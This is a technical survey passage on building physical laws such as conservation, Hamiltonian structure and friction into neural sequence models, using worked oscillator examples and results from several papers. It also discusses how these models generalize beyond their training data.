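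The COVID-19 test used the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. New infections depend on the numbers of susceptible and infected people, but the contact and removal rates are unknown and change over time. Wang and colleagues trained on data from five countries and tested on data from Ireland and Spain, using 160 irregularly spaced daily records as input to predict 80 days.

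Phy-SSM's extrapolation error was 0.200, compared with 0.521 for S5, the next best model. This was Phy-SSM's clearest advantage, although its results varied by about 0.075 between seeds and the test covered only two countries. During the observed period, the best models had almost equal errors, at 0.080 for Phy-SSM and 0.083 for ContiFormer, which combines a transformer with a neural ODE. The learned matrix does not by itself keep the total population constant, because its entries can change independently.

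For vehicles, the known equations did little more than define the velocities as the rates of change of position and heading. The mask also restricted which quantities could affect forward acceleration. The models took two seconds of motion as input, were trained on the next five, and then predicted a sixth second that training had not covered.

Over the first five seconds, the average position error was 1.88 for Phy-SSM and 1.90 for Wayformer, a transformer designed for this task. Wayformer had the smaller error at the end of that period, 4.95 against 5.10. In the sixth second, the average error was 6.21 for Phy-SSM, 7.05 for the next best model and 8.84 for Wayformer. Even such basic equations seem to help once predictions go past the training period.

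The gain was much smaller on simulated pendulum videos with heavy noise and missing frames. Phy-SSM's error on future frames was 0.1145, compared with 0.1185 for a latent ODE without physics.

### Known functions around learned ones

Adding a learned term to a known one is a special case of a more general form. Djeumou, Neary and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks with Physics-Informed Architectures and Constraints for Dynamical Systems Modeling*, write the state's rate of change as

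z′ = F(z, x, g₁, …, g_d)

F is a known function, and networks replace the unknown functions g₁ to g_d. The networks can appear anywhere inside F. For example, one network can predict a force, which a known formula converts into an acceleration. A differentiable solver simulates several steps, and training compares the whole rollout with recorded states. These recordings include the complete state, so the designer doesn't have to work out what its entries mean.

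Djeumou and colleagues also use knowledge that is hard to write as a formula. They apply it as constraints at thousands of chosen points in the state space, many of which have no measurements, using an augmented Lagrangian method.

Their first test was a double pendulum. They trained on one three-second recording of 300 points and tested on recordings that started from a wider range of states. The baseline used one network to learn the state's entire rate of change. A second model used the known formula for the accelerations in terms of two complicated functions, g₁ and g₂, and learned only those functions. It predicted better than the baseline.

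A third model added symmetries of g₁ and g₂ as soft constraints. For instance, reversing the signs of both angles while keeping the velocities the same must reverse the sign of g₁. Adding the symmetries cut the test loss by roughly another factor of ten. The average violation was about 100 times smaller than in the second model, but not zero, because the constraints were soft.

The larger test was Fetch, a simulated robot with 143 state variables and 10 control inputs. Djeumou and colleagues increased the built-in knowledge in stages:

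- The first model knew only that velocity is the rate of change of position.
- The second also knew the robot's mass matrix and Coriolis forces, and learned the motor and contact forces.
- The third added the Jacobian matrix, which relates contact forces to the robot's movement.
- The fourth added limits on the contact forces from the laws of friction.

Models with more prior knowledge made smaller prediction errors. The model with the mass matrix outperformed both the baseline and the first model at every training set size tested. Across the experiments, Djeumou and colleagues report improvements of more than two orders of magnitude over models without prior knowledge.

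The fourth model violated the friction constraints about 10,000 times less than the third. One of the two constraints, as printed, holds whenever the other does, so it may contain a misprint, and the result may come mainly from the other constraint.

Better predictions do not show that the networks learned the individual forces. In the second model, the motor and contact networks receive the same inputs and the model adds their outputs, so adding any function to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the motion unchanged. The Jacobian and the friction limits reduce this freedom, but the motor network can still compensate for errors in the contact force.

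### Known equations inside gated networks

Engineers who already use an LSTM or a GRU may prefer to add the equations to it. Yiğit, Forsberg and Daneshtalab (2026), in *Physics-Informed Recurrent Architecture with Embedded Thermodynamic Dynamics for Robust Sequence Modeling*, did this for the temperature of the air entering a diesel engine. Their update is a forward Euler step of an energy balance:

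T(n+1) = T(n) + Δ[(T_eq − T(n))/τ + q]

The temperature T moves towards an equilibrium T_eq with time constant τ. T_eq depends on the incoming air, the recirculated exhaust gas and the wall. One small network estimates the heat-transfer coefficient, which affects both T_eq and τ. Another estimates q, which represents sensor bias and anything else the equation omits.

Because q is unrestricted in this equation, it can hide mistakes in the physics. If the energy balance predicts a rise of 1 degree per second and the true rise is 0.5, setting q to −0.5 corrects the temperature but leaves the wrong heat-transfer coefficient in place. Besides the built-in equation, training includes a soft constraint in the form of a physics loss with weight λ. A separate network estimates the temperature for the data loss.

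Yiğit and colleagues compared it with an ordinary LSTM on four engine datasets. R² is the share of the variation a model explains, and it is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Test data | Mean absolute error, LSTM | Mean absolute error, with physics | R², LSTM | R², with physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, first set | 0.658 | 0.334 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Normal, second set | 0.890 | 0.509 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
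| Air leak | 1.288 | 0.928 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Clogged exhaust recirculation | 1.820 | 0.872 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

The errors fell on every set, including the two with faults. Training took 25,605 seconds instead of 1,929, about 13 times as long. Yiğit and colleagues claim better results than models that use physics only in the loss, but their tables compare their model only with the ordinary LSTM. The results therefore can't show whether the improvement came from the built-in equation, the physics loss or the extra networks.

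Gates can weaken a built-in equation in another way. Oddo (2026), in *PhyGRU*, replaced the candidate state of a GRU, its proposal for the next state, with a forward Euler step of a known equation. The usual gate γ, with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, then mixes the candidate with the old state:

z(n+1) = (1 − γ)z(n) + γ[z(n) + Δf(z(n))] = z(n) + γΔf(z(n))

The gate therefore multiplies each rate of change by a learned number. If the displacement's gate is 0.5, the displacement changes at half the speed stored in the state, so even the equation that defines speed no longer holds.

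Oddo's first test system was a damped spring driven by an external force, and the built-in equation had the correct form. The version with the lowest validation error had 39 parameters and a test error of 0.044, while the best ordinary GRU had 3,393 parameters and an error of 0.351. However, the learned ratio of stiffness to mass was 1.28 instead of the true 0.2. Gates for displacement and speed with a product of about 0.16 would compensate for this difference. Oddo also concludes that most of the adaptation occurred in the gate rather than in the physical parameters.

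The advantage disappeared when the spring's true stiffness and damping drifted over time. The version with the lowest validation error then had a test error of 3.06, compared with 0.35 for the best GRU. Each result comes from one random seed and one training trajectory, so these comparisons are preliminary.

### HiPPO and S4: equations for memory

Some state space models start from prescribed equations that don't describe the physics of the environment. In 2020, Gu, Dao and colleagues introduced HiPPO, in which a hidden state summarises all its past inputs. The state's entries are the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the input's history, and a differential equation updates them as new input arrives.

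A version with two entries shows how this works. Let m₀ be the average of the input x from time 0 to the present time t. Let m₁ be the same average after multiplying each past value by a weight that rises steadily from −1 at the start to 1 at the present. Differentiating these definitions gives

m₀′ = (x − m₀)/t

m₁′ = (x − m₀ − 2m₁)/t

The best straight-line approximation to the input at an earlier time s is then m₀ + 3m₁(2s/t − 1). For example, if x(s) = s, then m₀ = t/2 and m₁ = t/6, and the formula returns s exactly. More entries allow more complicated curves.

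These equations hold for any input, whether it comes from a pendulum or a random-number generator. Suppose the input is the frictionless oscillator's displacement, cos t. At the end of every full swing, the oscillator's displacement and momentum return to (1, 0), while m₀ and m₁ are both zero. The memory satisfies its equations exactly, but its state is not the displacement and momentum. If the memory has enough entries, a readout could estimate both from the stored history.

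S4 uses a HiPPO matrix without the factor 1/t, and Wang and colleagues describe HiPPO as S4's initialisation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) treats S4's matrices as model parameters. If training changes them, the model can stop following the memory equations it started with.

Phy-SSM uses both known and learned dynamics. The known pendulum equations apply only to the extended state (θ, ω, s, c). The layers that produce the learned matrix have their own hidden states, which store the history of states and inputs and can evolve in any way that helps predict the missing forces.

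## Keeping conserved quantities exact

Phy-SSM and the other hybrid models need at least part of the equations of motion. Sometimes a designer knows only that some quantity stays constant, such as the number of atoms of each element in a sealed reaction vessel or the total size of a closed population during an epidemic. The designer can then let a network learn the dynamics and build in only the conservation law.

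An invariant of the physical state z can be written as an equation g(z) = 0, and the states that satisfy it form the allowed set. For the oscillator released from (1, 0), g(z) = q² + p² − 1 and the allowed set is the unit circle. The designer can move each predicted state back onto the set, remove the part of the learned velocity that points off the set, or generate the motion from an energy function.

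### Projecting each new state

Projection replaces a predicted state z̃ with the nearest allowed state z*. The correction is perpendicular to the allowed set, so z* solves

z* = z̃ − Gᵀλ

g(z*) = 0

where G is the matrix of derivatives of g at z*, and λ holds one unknown number per constraint. For the unit circle, the solution is simply z* = z̃/|z̃|.

The first forward Euler step with Δ = 0.1 takes the oscillator from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1), which is 1.005 from the origin. Dividing both coordinates by that distance puts the state back on the unit circle, at (0.99504, −0.09950). Repeating this after every step keeps the energy exact.

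The timing is still wrong, because each step turns the state through arctan 0.1, or about 0.09967 radians, instead of 0.1. The state falls behind by about 0.00033 radians per step, or 0.033 radians after 100 steps. Forward Euler without projection has the same lag, because dividing the state by its length does not change its angle. Keeping an invariant exact therefore does not guarantee the correct trajectory. With m independent invariants and an n-dimensional state, the learned update still determines motion in n − m directions.

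Projection also needs the right value of the invariant, so it can't correct an error in the starting energy.

The projection is well defined if the constraints are locally independent and the predicted state is close enough to the set to have a single nearest point. For example, the origin has no single nearest point on the unit circle, because every point of the circle is equally near. Independence can fail because of how the designer writes the constraint. The equation (q² + p² − 1)² = 0 describes the same circle, but its derivatives are zero everywhere on it, so G no longer gives a direction for the correction.

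Some constraints imply others. If a bead must stay on a circular wire, its velocity must also be tangent to the wire. Correcting only the position can leave the velocity pointing off the wire, so the designer has to enforce both constraints.

### Projection in a recurrent network

*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2025) puts a projection step inside a recurrent network called PHRPINN, whose hidden state holds the physical quantities. At each step, an integrator updates the state using the sum of a known and a learned velocity, and the network then projects the result onto the states that satisfy the constraint. Projection also runs after training, so the constraint holds in new predictions, which a penalty used only in training can't guarantee.

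During training, gradients must pass back through the projection. A common approximation multiplies them by I − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G, which removes the component perpendicular to the allowed set. On the circle, only the component along the circle remains. The approximation leaves out the set's curvature, but for the Euler step above it differs from the exact derivative by only 0.5%.

The network's projection has a robust version, which solves the equations to a chosen tolerance, and a fast version, which linearises them once per step. Applying one linearised correction to the oscillator's Euler step gives a radius of 1.00001.

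Spotorno and colleagues tested the network on six simulated systems. On a rotating rigid body, the unconstrained version had a mean absolute error of 0.024 and a mean violation of 0.495. A soft penalty raised the error to 0.090 and barely reduced the violation. Projection lowered the error to 0.019. Across the benchmarks, fast projection generally kept mean violations around 10⁻⁷.

Projection could be slow and unstable. On a mass and spring, an ordinary physics-informed network trained in 5.2 seconds, while a neural ODE with robust projection took over 2.7 hours. Both models with robust projection produced invalid numbers on a predator–prey system. Spotorno and colleagues attribute this to fast-changing dynamics, made worse by explicit integrators and unscaled data. The neural ODE with fast projection failed on a nonlinear spring.

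Some of the network's advantage came from the known equations. On a robot arm, these equations already described the arm completely, so the correct learned term was zero. The network trained on 10% of the arm data and had a mean squared error of 0.00000035, against 0.0047 for a physics-informed network trained on all of it. On the mass and spring, where the network had to learn the whole restoring force, the physics-informed network did better. It also did better on the predator–prey system and, by a smaller margin, on two orbiting bodies. All the models used the same fixed training settings, so tuning might change these rankings.

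Some constraints need no projection. In a battery test, quantities such as the terminal voltage were functions of seven state variables, so the solver could compute those quantities directly. A version of the model with known battery equations and 68 trainable parameters predicted voltage better than a neural ODE with about 10,000.

### Correcting the velocity

A designer can instead correct the velocity before taking the step. If f is the learned velocity, she uses

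z′ = [I − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G] f(z)

Multiplying both sides by G gives Gz′ = 0, so g does not change. This is a tangent constraint, because the remaining velocity is tangent to the allowed set. At (1, 0), for example, a learned velocity of (0.05, −1) has an outward part of 0.05, and removing it leaves (0, −1).

The guarantee applies to continuous time, and a numerical step can break it. The oscillator's true velocity is already tangent to the circle, so the formula leaves it unchanged. Forward Euler still spirals outward, because a straight step along a tangent leaves a curved set such as the circle. Linear constraints, such as a fixed total, hold to within rounding error because they define flat sets, and a tangent step stays within a flat set.

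*PerFlow* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the continuous-time result for linear constraints in a model that turns random noise into physical fields. The starting state must satisfy the constraint, and the velocity must be tangent to the constraint set. To fix the total mass, the method shifts the noise to the correct average and subtracts each velocity field's own average. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the physics error was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the best competing model.

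*An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that automates the choice of method. It gives a large language model the equations and a list of invariants, and the language model writes code for a neural ODE whose form preserves the invariants. The guarantee depends on the code being correct, so the compiler also generates checks that measure violations.

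For chemical reactions, the generated model uses

c′ = B r(c)

where c holds the concentrations, r is a network, and the columns of B span all changes that conserve every element. On a reaction with five nitrogen and oxygen compounds, the mean violation was 0.0000011. It was 0.00011 with a soft penalty and 0.0068 with no constraint. The penalty also damaged the predictions, raising the mean squared error to 0.011, against 0.00000014 for the built-in constraint. The penalty's weight was fixed at 10, so a smaller one might have done less damage.

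Proportions must add up to 1 and can't be negative. The compiler handles both requirements by evolving the vector u of their square roots on a sphere and squaring the result. The equation is u′ = A(u)u, where A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). This makes uᵀu′ zero, so the velocity is tangent to the sphere. But the sphere is curved, and fourth-order Runge–Kutta does not keep u exactly on it. In a test with five competing species, the mean violation was 0.000028, 11 times smaller than without the constraint but well above rounding error. Projecting u back onto the sphere after each step would restore the total to 1.

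### The mass-conserving LSTM

In 2021, Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues had already built a conservation law into a recurrent network. Their mass-conserving LSTM treats its cells as stores of a substance, such as water in a river basin. With an inflow x, each step computes

m = R c(t) + i x(t)

c(t+1) = (1 − o) m

outflow = o m

The network learns R, i and o. Each column of R sums to 1, so R moves water between cells without changing the total. The entries of i also sum to 1 and divide the inflow among the cells. The entries of o lie between 0 and 1 and give the fraction of each cell's water that leaves.

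Suppose two cells hold 6 and 4 units of water, and 5 more arrive. If R moves no water between the cells and i is (0.6, 0.4), the cells then hold 9 and 6 units. With o = (0.5, 0), 4.5 units flow out of the first cell and 10.5 remain in the two cells, for a total of 15. The balance holds at every step without a projection or an integrator.

The network still determines how to divide the water, so its cells need not match the real soil and groundwater. If some water evaporates, the designer must provide an outflow for it. Otherwise, the model has to send that water to the river or keep it in a cell.

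### Generating motion from an energy function

A Hamiltonian H(q, p) gives a system's energy as a function of its positions and momenta. The motion follows from its derivatives:

q′ = ∂H/∂p, p′ = −∂H/∂q

In matrix form this is z′ = J∇H, where ∇H is the vector of derivatives of H. For the oscillator, J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and H = (q² + p²)/2, which gives q′ = p and p′ = −q. Since J is skew-symmetric, H′ = (∇H)ᵀJ∇H = 0, so H stays constant.

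A Hamiltonian neural network learns a function H and differentiates it to get the velocity. The learned H stays constant, but it may not be the true energy. Even if the true energy also stays constant, the speed can be wrong. For example, H = 0.45(q² + p²) keeps the oscillator on its circle but makes it turn 10% too slowly.

A least-action update starts from the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Adding it up over a path gives the action. Along a physical path, a tiny change to any intermediate position leaves the action unchanged to first order. For the oscillator, one step from position a to position b contributes

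L_d(a, b) = Δ[½((b − a)/Δ)² − ½((a + b)/2)²]

The position q(n) appears in the contributions of two steps, one ending there and one starting there. Setting the derivative of their sum with respect to q(n) to zero gives the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation. It rearranges to

q(n+1) = 2[(1 − Δ²/4)/(1 + Δ²/4)] q(n) − q(n−1)

The hidden state is now a pair of successive positions, which together encode velocity. With Δ = 0.1, the coefficient of q(n) is 1.990025, compared with 1.990008 for the exact motion. The amplitude stays constant, and the timing error is the same as for the implicit midpoint rule. The Hamiltonian form still depends on the integrator, and forward Euler makes its amplitude grow.

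Some conservative systems are not described by positions and momenta. For these, Yu and colleagues' compiler uses an invertible network to map the measured quantities to coordinates in which the Hamiltonian form applies. The invertible network adds eight blocks, each containing a three-layer network. They tested the compiler on predator and prey populations that rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Over a period ten times as long as the training period, its mean squared error was 0.00004, compared with 0.0104 for a neural ODE.

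A third model used the formula for the true invariant and penalised changes in it. Over twice the training period, the invariant deviated by 0.0002 in this model and 0.0004 in the Hamiltonian model. Over ten times the training period, the penalised model's deviation rose to 0.0006, while the Hamiltonian model's hardly changed. The test only continued the single training trajectory, so it did not show how the models handle new starting populations.

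### Properties that are easier to build than to test

Using a penalty requires calculating how badly a model violates a property. *Physics-Augmented Learning*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes properties that a program can test efficiently from those it can only generate.

Some properties can be either built into the architecture or encouraged with a penalty. For example, if a function should have the form f₁(x) + f₂(y), a designer can build it as the sum of two networks, or use one network and penalise its mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y, which is zero for any such sum.

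A designer can give a model a Lagrangian by choosing any suitable function L and deriving the accelerations from it. But Liu and colleagues know of no efficient general test for whether given accelerations could come from some L. For example, a test limited to the usual form of L, kinetic energy minus potential energy, would wrongly reject the damped equation q″ = −q − 0.2q′, which comes from L = e^(0.2t)(q′² − q²)/2.

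This example also shows that having a Lagrangian does not guarantee constant energy; L must also not depend explicitly on time. If the designer knows the energy function, a penalty is easy to write because a program can evaluate the energy at successive states.

### Invariants in a learned latent state

When a model learns its own coordinates, the conserved latent quantity may not correspond to the physical one. *Physics-Conforming Latent Twins* (Chung, Bu and Verma, 2026) treats conserving the latent quantity and matching it to the physical one as separate requirements. Its model encodes a state at one time, maps it directly to any other time and decodes the result, so a distant prediction takes one pass instead of many steps.

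A linear latent map z → Mz preserves a weighted sum wᵀz for every z if Mᵀw = w, and a quadratic energy zᵀQz, with Q symmetric, if MᵀQM = Q. The oscillator's rotation satisfies the second condition with Q = I. But if the decoder makes displacement and momentum 1% too large, the physical energy is 2% too high even though the latent energy is exact.

Chung and colleagues prove an upper bound on violations of conservation in terms of the model's approximation error, and prove that enforcing compatible constraints in the latent space tightens this bound. They report accurate predictions, with better conservation and long-term behaviour, on systems of ordinary and partial differential equations.

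*LaWM* (Xiao and Ghaffari, 2026) applies the least-action update to video. An encoder turns each frame into latent coordinates, and networks learn a mass for each coordinate and a potential energy. The model finds the next latent state by solving the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation. It starts with a guess that assumes constant velocity and corrects it a fixed number of times.

The update had the right form by design, but it needed training and enough corrections to be accurate. In a simple conservative test system, the learned energy drifted by 20% on average over 128 steps with one correction per step, 2.7% with four and 2.0% with eight. With an ordinary learned transition, it drifted by 72%. Removing the loss term that penalises errors in the solution raised the full model's drift to 27%.

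Xiao and Ghaffari also tested 12 types of motion, such as falling, sliding and rotating, using a score for how constant a physical quantity stays:

score = 1/(1 + standard deviation/|mean|)

For accelerating objects, LaWM scored 0.896, compared with 0.657 for NewtonGen, a physics-based video model. On circular motion, NewtonGen did better, scoring 0.979 to LaWM's 0.956. The score measures only how constant a quantity stays, so an object moving at the wrong constant speed scores a perfect 1. LaWM's score for acceleration exceeded the reference value of 0.849.

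A fairer test of the update compared LaWM with a model that used the same encoder, decoder and data, but generated a whole latent trajectory and then adjusted it to satisfy the same principle. LaWM scored 0.888 on average, and the other model scored 0.756. Training took about two hours on one A100 graphics processor for each type of motion, and 180 to 220 hours on four A100s for robot videos.

### Friction

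An update that conserves mechanical energy is wrong for a system with friction. If the oscillator obeys p′ = −q − 0.2p, its amplitude falls from 1 to about 0.37 in 10 time units, but projection onto the unit circle keeps it at 1. Spotorno and colleagues warn that projecting onto the wrong set can do more harm than integrating slightly wrong equations. In LaWM's comparison, the model that adjusted whole trajectories scored higher on damped oscillation (0.978 against 0.815) and on objects that changed size or shape.

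One reply is the port-Hamiltonian form:

z′ = (J − R)∇H + Bx

The term Bx represents outside forces, such as those from a motor. R is a symmetric matrix that represents energy loss, and a network can produce it as R = LLᵀ, where L is now a learned matrix. Without outside forces, H′ = −(∇H)ᵀR∇H, which can't be positive, so the learned energy never rises. For the damped oscillator, R has 0.2 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. PH-Dreamer, discussed later, uses this form in an agent's world model.

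The integrator can break this guarantee too. With forward Euler and Δ = 0.1, the damped oscillator's amplitude falls only to about 0.61 after 100 steps. If the friction coefficient is below 0.1, the amplitude grows, although the energy falls in the exact solution.

Another approach adds a separate network for forces that do not conserve energy. *Learning Physically Consistent Lagrangian Control Models Without Acceleration Measurements* (2025) describes one such model, augmented DeLaN, as a combination of a Lagrangian network and APHYNITY. The extra network can represent friction, but unless it is restricted, it can also represent part of the spring force in place of the Lagrangian network, as in other hybrid models.

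A designer can also include the heat that friction produces. If s is the heat energy, adding s′ = 0.2p² to the damped oscillator keeps (q² + p²)/2 + s constant. The GENERIC form extends this idea:

z′ = J∇E + M∇S, with J∇S = 0 and M∇E = 0

E is the total energy and S is the entropy. J is skew-symmetric. M is symmetric, and the dissipative term that contains it can't decrease the entropy. The two extra conditions prevent this term from changing the total energy and the reversible term from changing the entropy.

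Yu and colleagues tested this form on a damped oscillator connected to a heat bath. Over a span ten times as long as the training period, the mean squared error was 0.000001, compared with 0.00001 for a model with physics penalties and 0.00021 for a neural ODE. Like the previous test, this one continued a single training trajectory. The oscillator also slows down as it loses energy, so the later part of the test may have been easier than the beginning.

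### Contact

Contact changes momentum almost instantly. A ball that hits the floor at 5 metres per second and bounces up at 4 loses 36% of its kinetic energy. A smooth Hamiltonian for gravity alone produces neither the bounce nor the energy loss. The port-Hamiltonian form allows energy to fall, but with smooth functions it can only approximate the collision as a short period of very large forces, which requires small time steps.

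The floor also imposes an inequality constraint. The ball's height must be at least zero, which matters only when the ball touches the floor. Moving a ball that has sunk below the floor back to height zero corrects its position but doesn't determine its rebound speed. Spotorno and colleagues note that inequalities can make a projection non-unique or prevent gradients from passing through it.

Both Yu et al. and Xiao and Ghaffari leave contact to future work. LaWM still predicted robot videos that include contact better than RoboScape, an earlier model designed for such videos, with a relative depth error of 0.328 compared with 0.360. The reported measures cover images, depth and responses to commands, so they don't show whether the collisions had the right momentum or energy. Djeumou et al. instead learn the contact forces explicitly in their model of the Fetch robot.

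## Testing predictions beyond the training data

Yu and colleagues tested their conservative models by continuing a single training trajectory for up to ten times its length, which shows whether errors build up. But a frictionless pendulum passes through the same states on every swing, so a model can do well without reaching any state outside its training data. Separate tests are needed for a pendulum that is released from higher up, has a different length or is pushed over the top.

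### Four kinds of test

Suppose the training data cover ten seconds of swings of up to 30°.

| Test | Example | Knowledge that should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Later times | Predict the next 100 seconds | An accurate integrator and exact invariants |
| New starting points | Release from 90° | The force law, or its symmetries |
| New parameters | Double the length | Equations that contain the length explicitly |
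| New regimes | Push the pendulum over the top | The full form of the equations |

A state update that doesn't take time as an input performs the same calculation at step 10,000 as at step 10. Predicting later times is therefore difficult mainly because errors accumulate, and enforcing an invariant exactly stops some of those errors from growing.

Enforcing an invariant helps less when the pendulum is released from new starting conditions, because the projection step needs the invariant's correct value for each release. Enforcing a symmetry can extend what the model learned on one side of the pendulum's swing to the other side.

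A network that has learned the whole force on a pendulum at one length has no input for a different length. If the state update includes ω′ = −(g/l) sin θ, where l is the length, the designer only has to change l to make predictions for another pendulum.

The last test is the hardest for a learned force. Up to 30°, sin θ is almost a straight line. If a network extends that line to larger angles, it predicts a restoring force of about 3 at the top (in units where g/l = 1), where the true force is zero. The predicted pendulum then always swings back, however hard it is pushed.

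### Physics-informed networks outside their training region

A penalty affects training only at the points where it is evaluated. Bonfanti, Santana and colleagues tested networks outside the region containing those points in *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain* (2023). Their equation was u″ = f(x), where f is a known sum of five sine waves. They divided the interval from −π to π into thirds and trained 100 networks with different random starting weights to solve the equation on one third at a time. The networks were very accurate inside their own third and just beyond its edges. Further out, their predictions diverged from the solution and from one another.

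In most settings, the networks could not keep the error below 0.001 over an extra stretch a quarter as long as the training region. The exceptions had small training regions. Once there were enough points to learn the solution, adding more inside the region made little difference. Wider networks tended to overshoot outside it, and deeper ones flattened out.

The loss never used f outside the training region, so the networks had no information about f there. A numerical solver would have continued correctly because it uses f at every new point. A sequence model with a soft penalty has the same weakness at states that training never visits. The designer can evaluate the penalty at additional states, as Djeumou and colleagues did, or build the equation into the update.

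### Systems with several attractors

An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into, such as a rest point, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set. Its basin contains all the starting states that lead to it. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) studied what a model can learn about one basin from data recorded in another.

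The main example was the Duffing oscillator, set up so that it could settle at either of two rest points. Three widely used kinds of model, each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin, reproduced those trajectories but failed in the other basin. More data from the first basin did not help, although the same kinds of model could learn the whole system from data covering both basins.

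Göring and colleagues proved that this failure extends beyond the Duffing oscillator. If a class of models can represent any smooth system, infinitely many models in it fit the observed basin perfectly but have at least a fixed amount of error elsewhere. Training also tends to move models away from the correct solution. When the researchers took 20 models that had learned both basins and continued training them on only one, the error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the basin still used for training stayed almost the same.

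Knowing the form of the equations can help a model generalize beyond its training data. The SINDy method writes each rate of change as a weighted sum of terms from a list, such as q, p and q³, and sets most of the weights to zero. Göring and colleagues proved that if the list contains the right terms, one trajectory is normally enough to determine the whole system, including basins without data. When the list lacked the cubic term, SINDy's Duffing model was at best correct near the data.

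The theorem excludes trajectories that satisfy certain algebraic equations, and the frictionless oscillator shows why. On the unit circle q² + p² = 1, so these two systems produce the same motion:

q′ = p, p′ = −q

q′ = p(q² + p²), p′ = −q(q² + p²)

If the mass starts at (0.5, 0), the second system turns at a quarter of the correct speed. Choosing the system with fewer terms would give the first one, and a recording with a different amplitude would show which system is correct.

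Hybrid models may or may not predict motion correctly in a basin they weren't trained on. If the designer knows the form of every term and only a few coefficients are unknown, data from one basin may be enough. If an unrestricted network supplies part of the force, its output can take any value in the other basin.

### Predicting past a tipping point

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) worked on a related problem. They had data from a family of systems that differ in one parameter, and wanted to predict the behaviour beyond a tipping point, a parameter value at which the behaviour changes in kind. Daniel Durstewitz worked on both this paper and the 2024 study.

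A model for a family of related systems shares most of its weights across them and gives each system a learned number, or feature, that adjusts the weights. Setting the feature outside its training range should then predict new systems, but this often fails. Trede and colleagues found that one cause is that the feature usually affects all the weights, whereas a physical parameter typically appears in only a few terms of the equations. They therefore penalised unnecessary dependence on the feature. On the Lorenz system, they trained only at parameter values for which the motion settles at a rest point. The model trained with the penalty reproduced the chaotic behaviour well beyond the transition to chaos, while the model trained without it failed at the transition.

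A single feature also ties the position of a rest point to how quickly nearby states approach or leave it. Trede and colleagues used separate features for the position and the rate. On the Selkov oscillator, models trained only on steady states then predicted where oscillations would begin and end. Adding a second, unrestricted feature to the ordinary model did not have this effect.

The time step is another source of error. Suppose z′ = −kz and the time step is Δ = 0.1. One exact step multiplies z by e^(−0.1k), which is close to 1 − 0.1k for small k. A model that learned this straight line would multiply z by −1.5 at k = 25, where the correct factor is about 0.08, so its state would grow in magnitude instead of shrinking. Trede and colleagues could not remove this error from step-by-step models, but they derived a formula for the range in which it should stay small.

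These results suggest that a designer can sometimes predict a new regime without knowing the full equations. The method assumes that the parameter enters the equations linearly, or in some other single form, and affects few terms. The experiments also used data from many parameter values. They did not test whether a model can predict an unseen attractor at a parameter value in its training data, which was the problem in the Duffing experiment.

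### Video models without physical constraints

Video generators offer a comparison because they are usually trained without physical equations. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained such models from scratch on simple simulated motions, including a ball moving at constant speed. Their largest model for this experiment had 310 million parameters and was trained on three million videos. For speeds and sizes within the training range, its velocity error was 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it.

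The models seemed to imitate the most similar training videos. After training only on slow and fast balls, they tended to speed up or slow down balls of intermediate speed. When the training set contained fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. The physical law for this motion is constant velocity (v′ = 0), so one fixed row in a state update would have prevented both errors.

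The models did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. As the number of object combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, people judged fewer videos of new combinations physically implausible, with the share falling from 67% to 10%.

Later work found better extrapolation in models already trained on other video. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six pretrained video models, without a physics loss, to generate video of a hanging lamp during an earthquake. A real pendulum's period increases by 7.1% as the release angle rises from 10° to 60°. This effect made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training data, yet five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. One model, Wan, reproduced it from only a still frame in three of four random seeds.

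The training pendulums had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. In all 36 tests at 0.70 and 1.76 metres, Wan's swings matched lengths below the training range for the shorter pendulum and above it for the longer one. Two smaller models trained from scratch had about half of Wan's error on validation videos, but passed 14 to 18 of the 36 length tests. They also merged three hanging objects into one.

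The two studies are compatible. Kang and colleagues avoided pretraining so that it could not affect their results, whereas Wan's pretraining data may have included many swinging objects. The test lengths and angles were therefore new relative to the lamp videos, but perhaps not to the pretraining data. Li and colleagues also found that collisions remained difficult. When a rocking block hit the floor, it lost at most 31% of the speed it should have lost. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that current video generators capture physical regularities but do not enforce laws as hard constraints.

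### Why pointwise error misleads

These tests usually measure pointwise error, the difference between the predicted and true states at each moment. For a chaotic system, a useless model can have a lower pointwise error than a correct one.

Suppose a variable has a long-run variance of σ². If a model has the exact equations but a tiny error in its starting state, its predictions eventually diverge from the true trajectory. After that, the predicted and true values behave like two independent draws from the same distribution, so their mean squared difference is 2σ². A model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of σ², half that of the model with the correct equations.

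Pointwise error can also mislead when the system is not chaotic. When Li and colleagues removed some small added networks from a model, its position error rose 4.5-fold, mostly because its simulated pendulum behaved as if it were 10% too short. The model still passed all three of their physics tests for the pendulum. Conversely, supplying the true past motion reduced the rocking block's position error but did not correct its collisions.

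### Invariant measures and other long-run statistics

A better test for chaotic systems compares the long-term behavior of the model and the real system. This behavior can be described by an invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged. A researcher can estimate it by running the system for a long time and recording the fraction of time it spends in each region.

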